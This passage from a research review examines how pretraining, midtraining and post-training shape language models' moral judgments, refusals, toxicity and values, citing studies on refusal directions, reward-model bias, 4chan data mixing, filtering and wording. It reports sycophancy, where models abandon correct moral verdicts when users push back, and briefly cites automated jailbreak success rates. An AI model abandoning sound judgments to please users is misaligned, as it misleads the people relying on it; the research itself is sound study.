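They tested it on 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral judgments. All four base models reached at least 81% accuracy, although Llama-3.1-8B had scored barely above chance when asked directly. The method also beat the same models' chat versions. The results on ETHICS depended on the kind of question:

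| Type of question | Model | Asked directly | With the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Duties and justice | Llama-3.1-8B | about 58% | about 80% |
| Which outcome is more pleasant | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
| Which outcome is more pleasant | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |

A base model evidently contains much more moral knowledge than its direct answers suggest. How it got that knowledge is less clear. ETHICS had been public for years when developers trained these models, so their training data may have included some of the answers. The longer commonsense cases in ETHICS come from r/AmItheAsshole, so the training data may also have included those verdicts from the forum.

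### Tracing moral answers to training documents

Researchers can search a model's training data for the sources of its answers if the developer has published the data. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this for OLMo-2-32B using OLMoTrace. OLMoTrace searches the training data for exact matches to phrases in an answer and ranks the documents that contain them by relevance.

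The researchers traced 26,382 answers to moral questions in English. Of the documents the tool retrieved, 96.4% came from pretraining, 0.8% from midtraining and 2.8% from post-training. More than 90% came from a single filtered web crawl.

Pretraining supplies most of the model's text, so most chance matches would come from it even if it had taught the model nothing about morality. These figures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that moral answers come from pretraining. If post-training data made up as small a share of OLMo-2's text as it did for Tice and colleagues' models (under 1%), it appeared among the matches more often than that share would predict.

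The matches were also short and scattered. Only about 3.1% of the words and word pieces in the answers overlapped with the retrieved text, mostly in the middle of the model's reasoning rather than in its final verdict. The overlap was about the same for right and wrong answers. Farid and colleagues take this as a sign that the model generalises from many sources instead of copying, and they warn that a match doesn't establish that a document caused a judgment.

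Phrase matching can find false links and miss real ones. Two unrelated texts may share the words "it would be wrong to". And a model could learn from a thousand replies like the teacher's to condemn threats, yet answer without repeating a phrase from any of them.

Influence functions address the causal question more directly. They estimate how the loss on a particular answer would change if one training document counted slightly more during training:

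influence of d = −∇L(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

Here d is the document, L is the loss, and ∇ is the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters. H describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. A negative result means giving the document more weight would make the answer more likely. A document can have a large influence without sharing any phrase with the answer, because the calculation compares their effects on the network rather than their wording.

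A researcher could study reactions by adding up the estimated influence of every rebuttal in a corpus on a model's verdicts about hateful posts, then doing the same for every excuse. The sums would be approximations, because nobody can compute the Hessian, H, exactly for a model with billions of parameters. The influence formula also describes only small changes to the training data, and removing every rebuttal would be a large one.

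### Refusals before post-training

Base models refuse some harmful requests, although nobody has trained them to be assistants. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) credits this discovery to Kissane and colleagues (2024) and reports refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B. The base model refused 21% of 100 harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, while the finished Instruct version refused 98% of the harmful requests.

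The 21% is a rough figure because the researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". A base model might begin that way and then say something else.

Du and colleagues computed a direction from harmless to harmful requests in the base model, using the same kind of subtraction that Aziz and colleagues used on assistants. When they added this direction to the model's activity, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 59%. This is further evidence that the base model already had some internal mechanism for refusing, which a direction computed from its own activity could trigger.

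One explanation for refusal is that models learn it from human text, along with other reactions to wrongdoing. Someone who asks a forum how to make a bomb will get replies such as "I'm not helping you with that", and many fictional characters refuse to take part in crimes.

The Llama 3.1 base model may instead have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations. It came out in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT, and by then people had posted many such conversations online, including refusals. A base model trained on enough of them could imitate an assistant's refusal without having generalised from anything people wrote to each other. Filters such as the DCLM classifier, which gives higher scores to pages that resemble GPT-4 conversations, probably make this more likely.

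The two explanations imply different results. If refusals come from chatbot text, base models trained only on pages from before late 2022 should rarely refuse, and removing chatbot conversations from a newer corpus should eliminate most refusals. If human text is enough to produce refusals, models should still refuse in both cases, perhaps in less standard wording. Du and colleagues compared a base model with its assistant, which can't show which explanation is right. The question gets harder to settle as developers start deliberately adding refusals to pretraining data.

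### How post-training changes judgment and refusal

Post-training makes refusals much more frequent and changes how the network represents them. In Du and colleagues' comparison, the base model's refusal direction had little in common with the assistant's. Adding the assistant's own direction made the assistant refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Another developer had built a different assistant from the same base model using only example conversations, and in that assistant the base model's direction produced refusals 85% of the time. How much of the base model's representation of refusal survives seems to depend on the kind of post-training.

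Post-training hardly changed the direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. A probe trained on the base model's activations classified statements from the assistant's activations about as accurately as a probe trained on the assistant itself. So post-training can largely rebuild a behaviour while barely changing one kind of knowledge.

Post-training affects moral representations differently across models. Yu and colleagues found that it made care stand out much more clearly in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity in Mistral-7B, but made all five moral foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama also became more consistent. Posts about a foundation fell on the wrong side of the comparison posts in 33% of its layers before post-training and 4% after.

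In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested whether models keep their moral verdicts when a user disagrees, using 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. In one test case, a user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, added a user's reply, and asked the model for its verdict again. The reply may state the opposite opinion, ask "Are you sure?", or make a neutral remark.

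Their measure is the difference in the probability that the model abandons the first verdict after the user disagrees and after a neutral remark. It was 0.54 for the base version of OLMo-3 7B. Most of that appeared during midtraining, when the measure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps after the developers introduced data with instructions and answers. The timing suggests that those data caused the increase, though nobody trained a version without them.

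In most of the histories, models already gave in to users before post-training, which then raised or lowered this tendency by a median of 0.11. This fits poorly with the common view that models learn to agree with users because human raters reward agreement.

Post-training largely determined which questions a model gave in on. Huang and Cai tried to predict this from earlier stages of training, on a scale where 0 means a stage adds no useful information and 1 means perfect prediction. For six assistants that shared base models with others, the base model scored at most 0.15. An earlier version of the same assistant, saved late in post-training after it had learned from preferences between answers, scored between 0.85 and 0.98.

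At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B changed its verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark, which is close to tossing a coin. A base model may contain enough moral knowledge for a careful search to extract good verdicts, even though any single answer is unreliable.

### Values that reward models inherit

Many developers use a reward model in post-training. This is a language model that they retrain to score answers, using pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. The assistant then learns to write answers that score highly. If the scores reflected only the raters' preferences, they wouldn't depend on which language model the developers started from.

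Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that it does matter. They gave ten leading reward models 54 prompts like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer. They then compared how the models ranked words from two lists that psychologists had compiled. One covers agency (individual achievement), with words such as "success", and the other covers communion (relationships), with words such as "love".

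For positive prompts, reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing ever. Among words related to moral foundations, the Llama-based models favoured authority and fairness for positive prompts, and the Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. The word probabilities of the original pretrained models showed the same split between agency and communion.

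The standard formula for this kind of training shows why an inherited preference matters:

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is its reward, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The original model's values affect the result through p_old, and also through r if the reward model has inherited them.

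Suppose a model answers "love" 80% of the time and "freedom" 20%. If the raters' preferences give "freedom" enough extra reward to double its odds, its share rises to 33%. But if the reward model has kept an equally strong preference for "love", the odds of "freedom" halve and its share drops to 11%. (These percentages are invented.)

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data to see whether more human preference data would remove the difference. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed during training. With 77,000 preference pairs, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Largely closing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then a gap remained between Qwen models and the other two families. One pair of reward models from another team still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because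 that team's method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

Because the data and settings were the same, these experiments show that the choice of starting model causes the difference. They don't show which feature of pretraining is responsible, since Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their web text, and the versions used had already had some post-training. Preferring "freedom" to "love" is also very different from judging a threat against a family. Still, the result makes it plausible that attitudes to wrongdoing absorbed in pretraining could also survive a fair amount of preference training.

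### Losing the other point of view

Post-training can also make a model worse at representing views it no longer favours. The formula for reward training partly explains why. If every answer from one view earns at least Δ more reward than every answer from another, training multiplies the odds of the first view by at least exp(β·Δ), where β sets how strongly reward shifts the odds. With a gap of 0.1 and β at 10, the odds rise by a factor of at least 2.7. With β at 50, they rise by a factor of at least 148, so a model that was evenly divided would give the first view more than 99% of the time.

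In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested what training changes besides a model's usual answer. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individual choice and loyalty to a group. They trained copies of three models towards one side or the other. As training went on, they checked which side each model took by default, whether it could argue for either side when told to, and whether it could identify which answer belonged to which side.

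The models soon took the trained side almost every time, including on topics they hadn't seen in training. They also became worse at following instructions to take the other side. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify the other side's answer, so they were seldom just declining to give it. The decline came later when the models answered in their own words, and some could still argue for a view after they had stopped choosing its answer from a list.

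Much of the lost ability was easy to restore. After brief extra training on identifying which answer expressed which value, Llama-3.1 went from near zero to over 90% both at identifying the two sides and at taking either one on request, while mostly keeping its trained default. Some of this recovery may come from the similarity between the prompts for the two tasks.

Dierking and colleagues stress that they trained on one value at a time to isolate the effect, whereas developers of real assistants combine many aims. Their dilemmas also don't involve wrongdoing. If the effect extends to wrongdoing, an assistant trained to condemn the man in the hostel thread might become worse at explaining why a neighbour would excuse him, which could make it less useful for mediating the dispute. One-sided training might also help explain why the assistants that Russo and colleagues tested so often settled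 on a single verdict where people were divided.

The researchers propose setting a target for how often each point of view should appear and penalising the model for straying from it. In the ideal case, the resulting share of view s is proportional to

p(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α

Here p is the share that ordinary reward training would produce, q is the target share, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target counts. With a 99-to-1 split from ordinary training, an even split as the target and an α of 0.5, the less favoured view appears about 9% of the time instead of 1%. In two preliminary tests on a Llama model, the method moved the balance of views on one value closer to its target, while the model still learned to favour the rewarded side of another value.

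## How much harmful text to keep in the training data

Developers usually remove toxic text from pretraining data because models trained on it write more of it. But post-training builds on what a model learned in pretraining, so a model that has seen little toxic text may be harder to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding posts from the forum 4chan to clean web text. The experiment provides causal evidence using human-written text, but the models were small and it mainly measured toxicity, not moral judgment.

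### Mixing clean web text with 4chan

Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. To a fixed amount of C4, the word-filtered web corpus, they added 4chan text in steps of five percentage points, from none to 25%. The total rose from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. Every version saw the same amount of clean text, so a shortage of it can't explain any damage. They trained each mixture twice, from different random starting points.

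In the toxicity test, the models continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a set of hostile and benign statements about 13 demographic groups. They also continued 3,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of web text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. The Perspective classifier scored the continuations from 0 to 100.

The researchers then tried to correct the models. The simplest method was to prompt them for respectful, unbiased output. Another was steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it generates text. The researchers used probes to find the 30 attention heads (parts of the network that carry information between tokens) that best separated toxic from harmless text, and pushed the activity there away from toxicity at one of three strengths. They also tried further training on example conversations and, in a method called DPO, on pairs of better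 and worse answers.

### Why a rare concept may be hard to suppress

A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues call this entanglement and measure it for concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all other concepts j

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1, so the measure is the concept's largest cosine with any other concept, ignoring the sign.

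Suppose a model has seen little toxic text, and its direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with its direction for religion. A push of two units away from toxicity then also moves the model 1.6 units along the religion direction, which could spoil a harmless answer about mosques. If more toxic text had reduced the overlap to 0.2, the same push would move it only 0.4 units. (These numbers are invented.)

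Overlap can't disappear altogether. With N directions in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the largest overlap is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)·M))

For three directions on a flat page, this is 0.5. Moving one direction away from the other two pushes those two closer together, so making the concept of toxicity clearer may make other concepts less clear.

Li and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy network with four dimensions, which learned 12 sequences from three artificial sources. They varied how much data one source supplied. When that source was rare, its sequences were more entangled than the rest. As its data increased, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

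For the Olmo models, they trained probes to classify 8,960 ToxiGen statements. Accuracy was about one percentage point higher, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one with none, and more of its attention heads were especially accurate. This is evidence that the model represented toxicity more clearly, but it is less direct than the evidence from the toy experiment, the only one that measured overlap between directions.

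### Results at each proportion

Without correction, more 4chan text made the models more toxic, at least up to 20% of the training data. After correction, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was less toxic than the clean one. The table compares these two models, and lower scores are better. The loss is measured on ordinary web text, and a rise means the correction has damaged the model's general ability.

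| Correction | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
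| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The losses fit the entanglement account less well than the toxicity scores do. If toxicity overlapped less with other concepts in the 4chan model, steering should have damaged that model less. But strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. The same strength setting may affect one model more strongly than the other, so it is fairer to compare their toxicity at similar losses. On ToxiGen the 4chan model still does much better. Weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and at a much lower loss. On RealToxicityPrompts it has no advantage at a loss of about 2.85.

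At every steering strength, toxicity was lowest when harmful text made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher proportions but stayed below the clean model's. The next table gives the results of further training, along with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The MMLU figures compare models trained on equal numbers of tokens.

| Share of 4chan | MMLU accuracy | ToxiGen after conversations | ToxiGen after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts after conversations | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO |
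|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.2% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 31.5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 32.1% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 25.8 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 32.4% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 32.8% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 26.4 | 16.0 |
| 25% | 31.4% | – | – | – | – |

The benefit of 4chan text was large with DPO and small with example conversations. In both cases it stopped growing when 4chan text made up somewhere between 10% and 15% of the training data. General ability hardly changed. The models were weak throughout on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, and their average on eight other tests stayed at 51% or 52%.

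Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best proportion by experiment and don't recommend 10% for other models. The 10% figure is the share of training data that came from 4chan, not the share that was toxic. No commercial corpus consists of only C4 and one forum.

The models were not asked for moral judgments, and the only test of harmful requests was an automated attack that searched for prompts to make the models comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the one trained with 10% 4chan data. Strong steering cut these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the two steered models is 15 of the 200 requests, which could be chance.

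### Whether the replies mattered

The 4chan dataset that Li and colleagues used contains a good deal of text that isn't toxic, although they describe 4chan as almost completely toxic. The dataset, from *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020), has 134.5 million posts from the site's "Politically Incorrect" board, in whole threads averaging 39.6 posts. Perspective scored only 37% of the posts above 0.5 for toxicity. It probably missed some hatred written in the board's slang, but by this measure a mixture with 10% 4chan may contain less than 4% toxic text.

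Some of the remaining posts may be objections. Nobody has counted them, but Hickey and colleagues found that about 7% of the replies to newcomers in Reddit's hate forums were counterspeech. At that rate, an average 4chan thread would contain two or three objections. Moderators contributed almost none, because they seldom intervene on this board and the threads they delete simply disappear. About 6% of threads were gone when researchers tried to copy them, apparently because moderators had deleted them.

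The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model sees harmful speech along with any replies to it. The benefit may come entirely from the harmful speech. In the toy network, which had no reactions to learn from, a rare feature became more distinct just because it appeared more often.

Replies could still have helped a model learn to recognise hatred, and with it the direction needed for steering. To predict that somebody will object to a post, a model has to detect what is objectionable in it. It could learn the same thing from approving replies, because approval of a slur also depends on the slur, but only objections would teach it that people condemn hatred.

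A third possibility is that the models benefited from informal conversation of any kind. C4 contains less slang and argument than 4chan, and Li and colleagues did not train a comparison model on an equal amount of harmless forum talk.

Researchers could separate these explanations by adding one of three mixtures to the same clean corpus. The first would contain harmful posts followed by objections. The second would keep those posts but replace each objection with a neutral reply of the same length, and the third would have harmless posts with neutral replies. If T is a model's toxicity after the same correction, then

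benefit of objections = T(harmful posts, neutral replies) − T(harmful posts, objections)

benefit of harmful posts = T(harmless posts, neutral replies) − T(harmful posts, neutral replies)

The researchers would also need to test the model's verdicts and refusals, since objections might improve those without affecting toxicity. A variant that needs fewer resources would leave the threads intact and switch off the loss on the objections, so that the model processes them as context but isn't trained to write them.

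Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used this kind of control to test filtering. They trained small BERT-like models on a corpus of 100 million words. Removing the toxic and hateful sentences, 3.39% of the total, made a model less likely to prefer stereotyped sentences to alternatives. Removing an equal number of harmless sentences hurt general performance about equally but didn't reduce bias as much, so the smaller corpus can't fully explain the improvement.

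### The case for filtering out toxic text

Older evidence strongly supports filtering if the aim is a base model that writes less toxic text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing every document above a given Perspective toxicity score. They sampled 25 continuations of each toxic prompt and recorded how often at least one was toxic. They also tested an output filter, which generated up to four candidates for each continuation and used a separate classifier to choose one with low toxicity.

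| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic at least once | Toxic at least once, with output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 31% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 16% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 13% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 8% |

Here cleaner pretraining and later correction worked well together. One reason may be that the output filter used a separate classifier, so its performance didn't depend on how well the model itself represented toxicity. But Welbl and colleagues also tried steering the model's internal activity, and the filtered model again did better. With steering, the figure was 76% for the unfiltered model and 37% for the most heavily filtered one.

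This result appears to conflict with Li and colleagues', but the two experiments covered different ranges of toxic text. Only 0.6% of C4's documents are toxic, so Welbl and colleagues compared very little toxic text with even less. They also used a different steering method, which had a weaker effect. Toxic text might make correction easier only once there is enough of it for the model to form a clear concept of toxicity.

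Filtering also has drawbacks. Welbl and colleagues' filtered models became worse at predicting text about marginalised groups or in their dialects, partly because toxicity classifiers wrongly flag such text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering by toxicity made models with 1.5 billion parameters less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it, even after training on labelled examples. For identification, the guide recommends removing the least toxic documents instead. Li and colleagues also found that their models got better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan data in training rose.

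In Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment, the proportion and the amount of harmful text rose together, so their effects could not be separated. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) separated them for image generators in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same model on collections in which 0%, 1.2%, 5% or 9.6% of the images were unsafe, and the share of unsafe output was 16.6%, 20.6%, 25.5% and 26.4%, respectively. When they put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of one million instead of eight million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, so the proportion mattered more than the number.

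Almost all of the unsafe images came from prompts designed to elicit them. Fine-tuning on entirely safe images then raised the clean model's rate of unsafe images by 8.7 percentage points, so later training can undo much of the benefit of filtering. Pictures of violence don't come with rebuttals that a model could learn from.

A model with low toxicity after correction may also be easier to make toxic again. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares models trained earlier on examples of compliance with harmful requests to models without that exposure. After the same safety training, both groups refused at similar rates, but further training on harmful answers made the previously exposed models unsafe sooner. Examples of compliance are quite different from hateful forum posts, but researchers should test whether a corrected 4chan model returns to toxicity faster than one trained without 4chan data.

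### Dangerous knowledge and offensive speech

The best recent results for filtering concern technical knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. The simplest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which excluded about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats but matched unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

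O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for knowledge because a fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, while a tendency to insult people requires no such facts and can be learned from many sources. The evidence so far fits this hypothesis. The man in the hostel thread needed no technical knowledge to call families vermin. Even if a filter removed his post and every post like it, the model would still learn the word from pages about pest control.

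Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, offer an explanation of why the two cases also differ for refusals. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed medical words and phrases from the training data, but kept the rest of each document. They trained models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse medical questions. The filtered model refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests.

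This seems to contradict the finding that models need to see toxic text to recognise it. Rathi and Radford argue that the filtered model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That method doesn't work for toxicity, because the words in an insult are familiar from harmless contexts. The filtered models were also poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, as expected if all medical text was equally unfamiliar to them. Not every filter helped. A model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

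Harmful text can also be useful as something to train against. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text they had to train each model on for it to match an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion parameters, it took 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering combined with the loss-raising steps.

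Filtering alone looks much less durable in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment than in O'Brien and colleagues', but the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well it answered difficult questions. Filtered knowledge may also be harder to restore in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that recovering knowledge of viral proteins took more resources as model size increased.

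Suppressing medical knowledge damaged knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, more than it damaged general knowledge. Suppressing hate speech might similarly damage a model's ability to model the most closely related text, which quotes hate speech and objects to it. A model trained to assign slurs a low probability would tend to do the same when they appear in a rebuttal.

A developer could therefore remove instructions for making a weapon and keep arguments about whether anyone should use it. The teacher's reply in the hostel thread would be kept, because it contains nothing that would help an arsonist. Filtering is harder when a page mixes the two, such as a news report that condemns an attack and explains how the attacker built the bomb. For these pages, Rathi and Radford's method of removing only the technical passages looks more promising than discarding the whole page.

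The same tools can remove opinions as easily as instructions. *Position* (2026) warns that governments and companies could use AI safety methods for censorship, and that filtering a public dataset affects every model trained on it, possibly without the developers' knowledge. Removing a recipe for a pathogen leaves a gap in a model's knowledge of chemistry or biology that a test can find. But if somebody removed one side of a moral argument, the model might present the other side as what everyone thinks.

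## Whether wording and stated reasons change what a model learns

In the hostel thread, the teacher answered the man's post with facts about the children and the street. Somebody else could have answered with the single word "Disgusting". Both replies condemn the post, and a careful filter would keep both. Researchers have tested whether a model learns more from one kind of text than the other by training models on passages that treat the same subject in different ways. The evidence is mostly causal, but nearly all of the text is synthetic, and none of it is replies from a real forum.

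### Ten features of wording

In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested ten features of writing about animal welfare. They built 1,000 pairs of passages on 100 topics, 100 for each feature. Both passages in a pair describe the same kind of scene in about 140 characters, but only one has the feature. In one pair for moral vocabulary, the first passage asserts a moral duty to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts, because neglecting them is a form of cruelty. The second mentions a protocol for removing them and gives the increased risk of obstruction and contamination as the reason.

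The researchers further trained two base models, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion, on each set of 100 passages, repeating each training run five times with different random seeds. They then measured the probability each model assigned to two prewritten answers to each of 50 questions. One question is whether shoppers should switch to cage-free eggs. Both answers acknowledge that caged hens suffer, but one concludes that cage-free is the right choice and the other that its costs outweigh the gains. The paired answers share almost all their words about animal welfare, so a model can't assign one a higher probability just because it was trained on more words like "suffering".

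The preference score for a question is

(1/n) · Σ log p(a_t | question, a_<t) − (1/m) · Σ log p(b_t | question, b_<t)

Here a is the pro-animal answer, with n tokens, and b is the other answer, with m tokens. The effect of a feature is the average score after training on passages that have it, minus the average score after training on their partners.

| Feature | Effect on Llama 1B | Effect on Mistral 7B |
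|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("conclusively confirmed") | +0.192 | +0.013 (n.s.) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (n.s.) |
| Evaluative claims ("admirable") | +0.164 | +0.039 (n.s.) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Happening now, not years ago | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 (n.s.) | n.s. |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
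| Hedging ("possibly") | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Effects marked "n.s." were not statistically significant. An effect of 0.174 means that moral vocabulary multiplied the relative probability of the pro-animal answer by about 1.19 for each token.

Brazilek and Dunn's explanation is that the seven features with positive effects show the writer's position, while hedging and sensory detail leave it out. This fits moral vocabulary well but is less convincing for some of the others. A passage reporting that sensors have conclusively confirmed the presence of a trapped animal takes no moral position. Severe harm had one of the most consistent effects, yet a passage about an animal bleeding from deep cuts describes a scene, and Brazilek and Dunn advise writers to do more than that.

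Both models already preferred the pro-animal answer to 48 of the 50 questions before this training, with average scores of 0.774 for Llama and 0.594 for Mistral. Passages with moral vocabulary raised Llama's score to 0.891, while their neutral partners lowered it to about 0.72. Most other training lowered Llama's score whether or not the passages had the feature being tested. Certainty has the largest effect in the table because the uncertain passages lowered the score to 0.496, while the certain ones lowered it only to 0.688.

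The results for certainty and hedging are also hard to reconcile. The two features are nearly the same contrast in reverse, because each hedged passage is paired with a plain assertion. Yet Llama scored 0.805, above its starting point, after training on the plain assertions in the hedging pairs, and well below its starting point after training on the assertions in the certainty pairs. The 0.117 difference is larger than several of the effects in the table, and it must come from something other than how sure the writer sounds.

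Repeating the training with the same 100 passages shows that an effect didn't come from chance in the training process, but another 100 passages with the same feature might not produce it. The result for moral vocabulary on Mistral is also borderline (p = 0.049), and because the researchers tested ten features, it could be due to chance.

The study covers one subject, and further training on a hundred short passages is very different from pretraining on trillions of tokens. Brazilek and Dunn call it an open question whether the effects would appear at that scale. Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a research group that wants models to give animals more weight, and the paper's advice is for people who write on animals' behalf.

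### Why moral words might teach a stance

The next-token loss suggests one reason moral vocabulary could matter. Training on the passage about cruelty raises the probability the model gives to a moral reason after a trapped animal is mentioned, while training on its partner raises the probability of contamination risk in the same place. The neutral passage therefore supplies a competing reason, and the model may learn from it that people who write about trapped animals care about ventilation.

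Wording is also evidence about the writer. As an invented example, suppose that half of the people who write about trapped animals care strongly about them, and that 30% of these writers use a word like "cruel", compared with 5% of the others. The probability that a passage's writer cares strongly is then 86% if the passage contains such a word and 42% if it doesn't. If further training shifts a model towards the kind of person who would have written the new text, neutral passages would shift it slightly towards people who care less. Nobody has tested whether this happened to Llama.

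In an earlier attempt, Brazilek and Dunn measured how well the trained models predicted text about animal welfare, and moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects. Those effects almost vanished when they rebuilt the pairs so that both passages contained the same number of words about animal welfare, because the models had been learning vocabulary. The final test matches the vocabulary of the answers, which removes most of this problem, but the training passages still differ in vocabulary. The pro-animal answers also tend to be plain statements, while the others concede a point before arguing the other way, so a model just trained on a hundred hedged sentences might favour those other answers for their grammar.

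The same distinction matters for the one study here that used text people wrote for the public web. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) examined 125 edits that volunteers made to Wikipedia to add sourced material on animal welfare. They trained the small Llama model on 118 of the edited sections and 118 unrelated chunks of Wikipedia, and estimated how much each document improved the model's predictions on 80 questions about animal welfare. In all five runs, the ten most influential documents were all sections the volunteers had edited.

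The sections that ranked near the top most often had concrete, dated detail. One recorded a restaurant group's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens and a charity's criticism of its slow progress. Brief statements of a politician's position ranked low. This does not necessarily conflict with the advice to assert a position, because the two studies measured different things. Brazilek and colleagues measured prediction and did not test which side the model would take. A dated promise helps a model predict text about that company's policy, whatever the model's stance on cages.

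### Documents about compassion

The same research group had earlier tried to teach compassion without making moral demands. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes experiments using about 2,700 documents written by a language model, such as policy memos, research abstracts and news articles. The documents present concern for animals as something competent institutions consider because it improves results, and many claim that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for other species. Their statistics are made up. None of the documents tells the reader to care about animals, because the researchers wanted to avoid training a model to repeat moral phrases.

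They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant on these documents and another on a similar number of questions and answers about animals, in which an assistant gives compassionate replies. Both copies then answered the 26 questions in ANIMA, a test about situations such as moving a colony of foxes out of a city park. A language model graded each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it considered the animals' interests and offered less harmful alternatives. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%.

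The gap can't be attributed to format alone, because the documents were much longer and the researchers applied the loss only to the assistant's replies, as developers of assistants usually do. The first copy therefore learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion, 27 times the second copy's 0.19 million. The two sets also differed in content. One question asks whether yaks on organic farms are more likely to suffer brutal treatment, and the answer begins by agreeing. When the researchers reworded such questions neutrally, a gap between documents and answers remained.

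These documents worked without the explicit moral vocabulary that *Assert, don't describe* recommends. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the text consistently favouring one side, since the documents do that on every page without words like "cruel". But the experiments differ in too many other ways, including the amount of text, to show which style works better.

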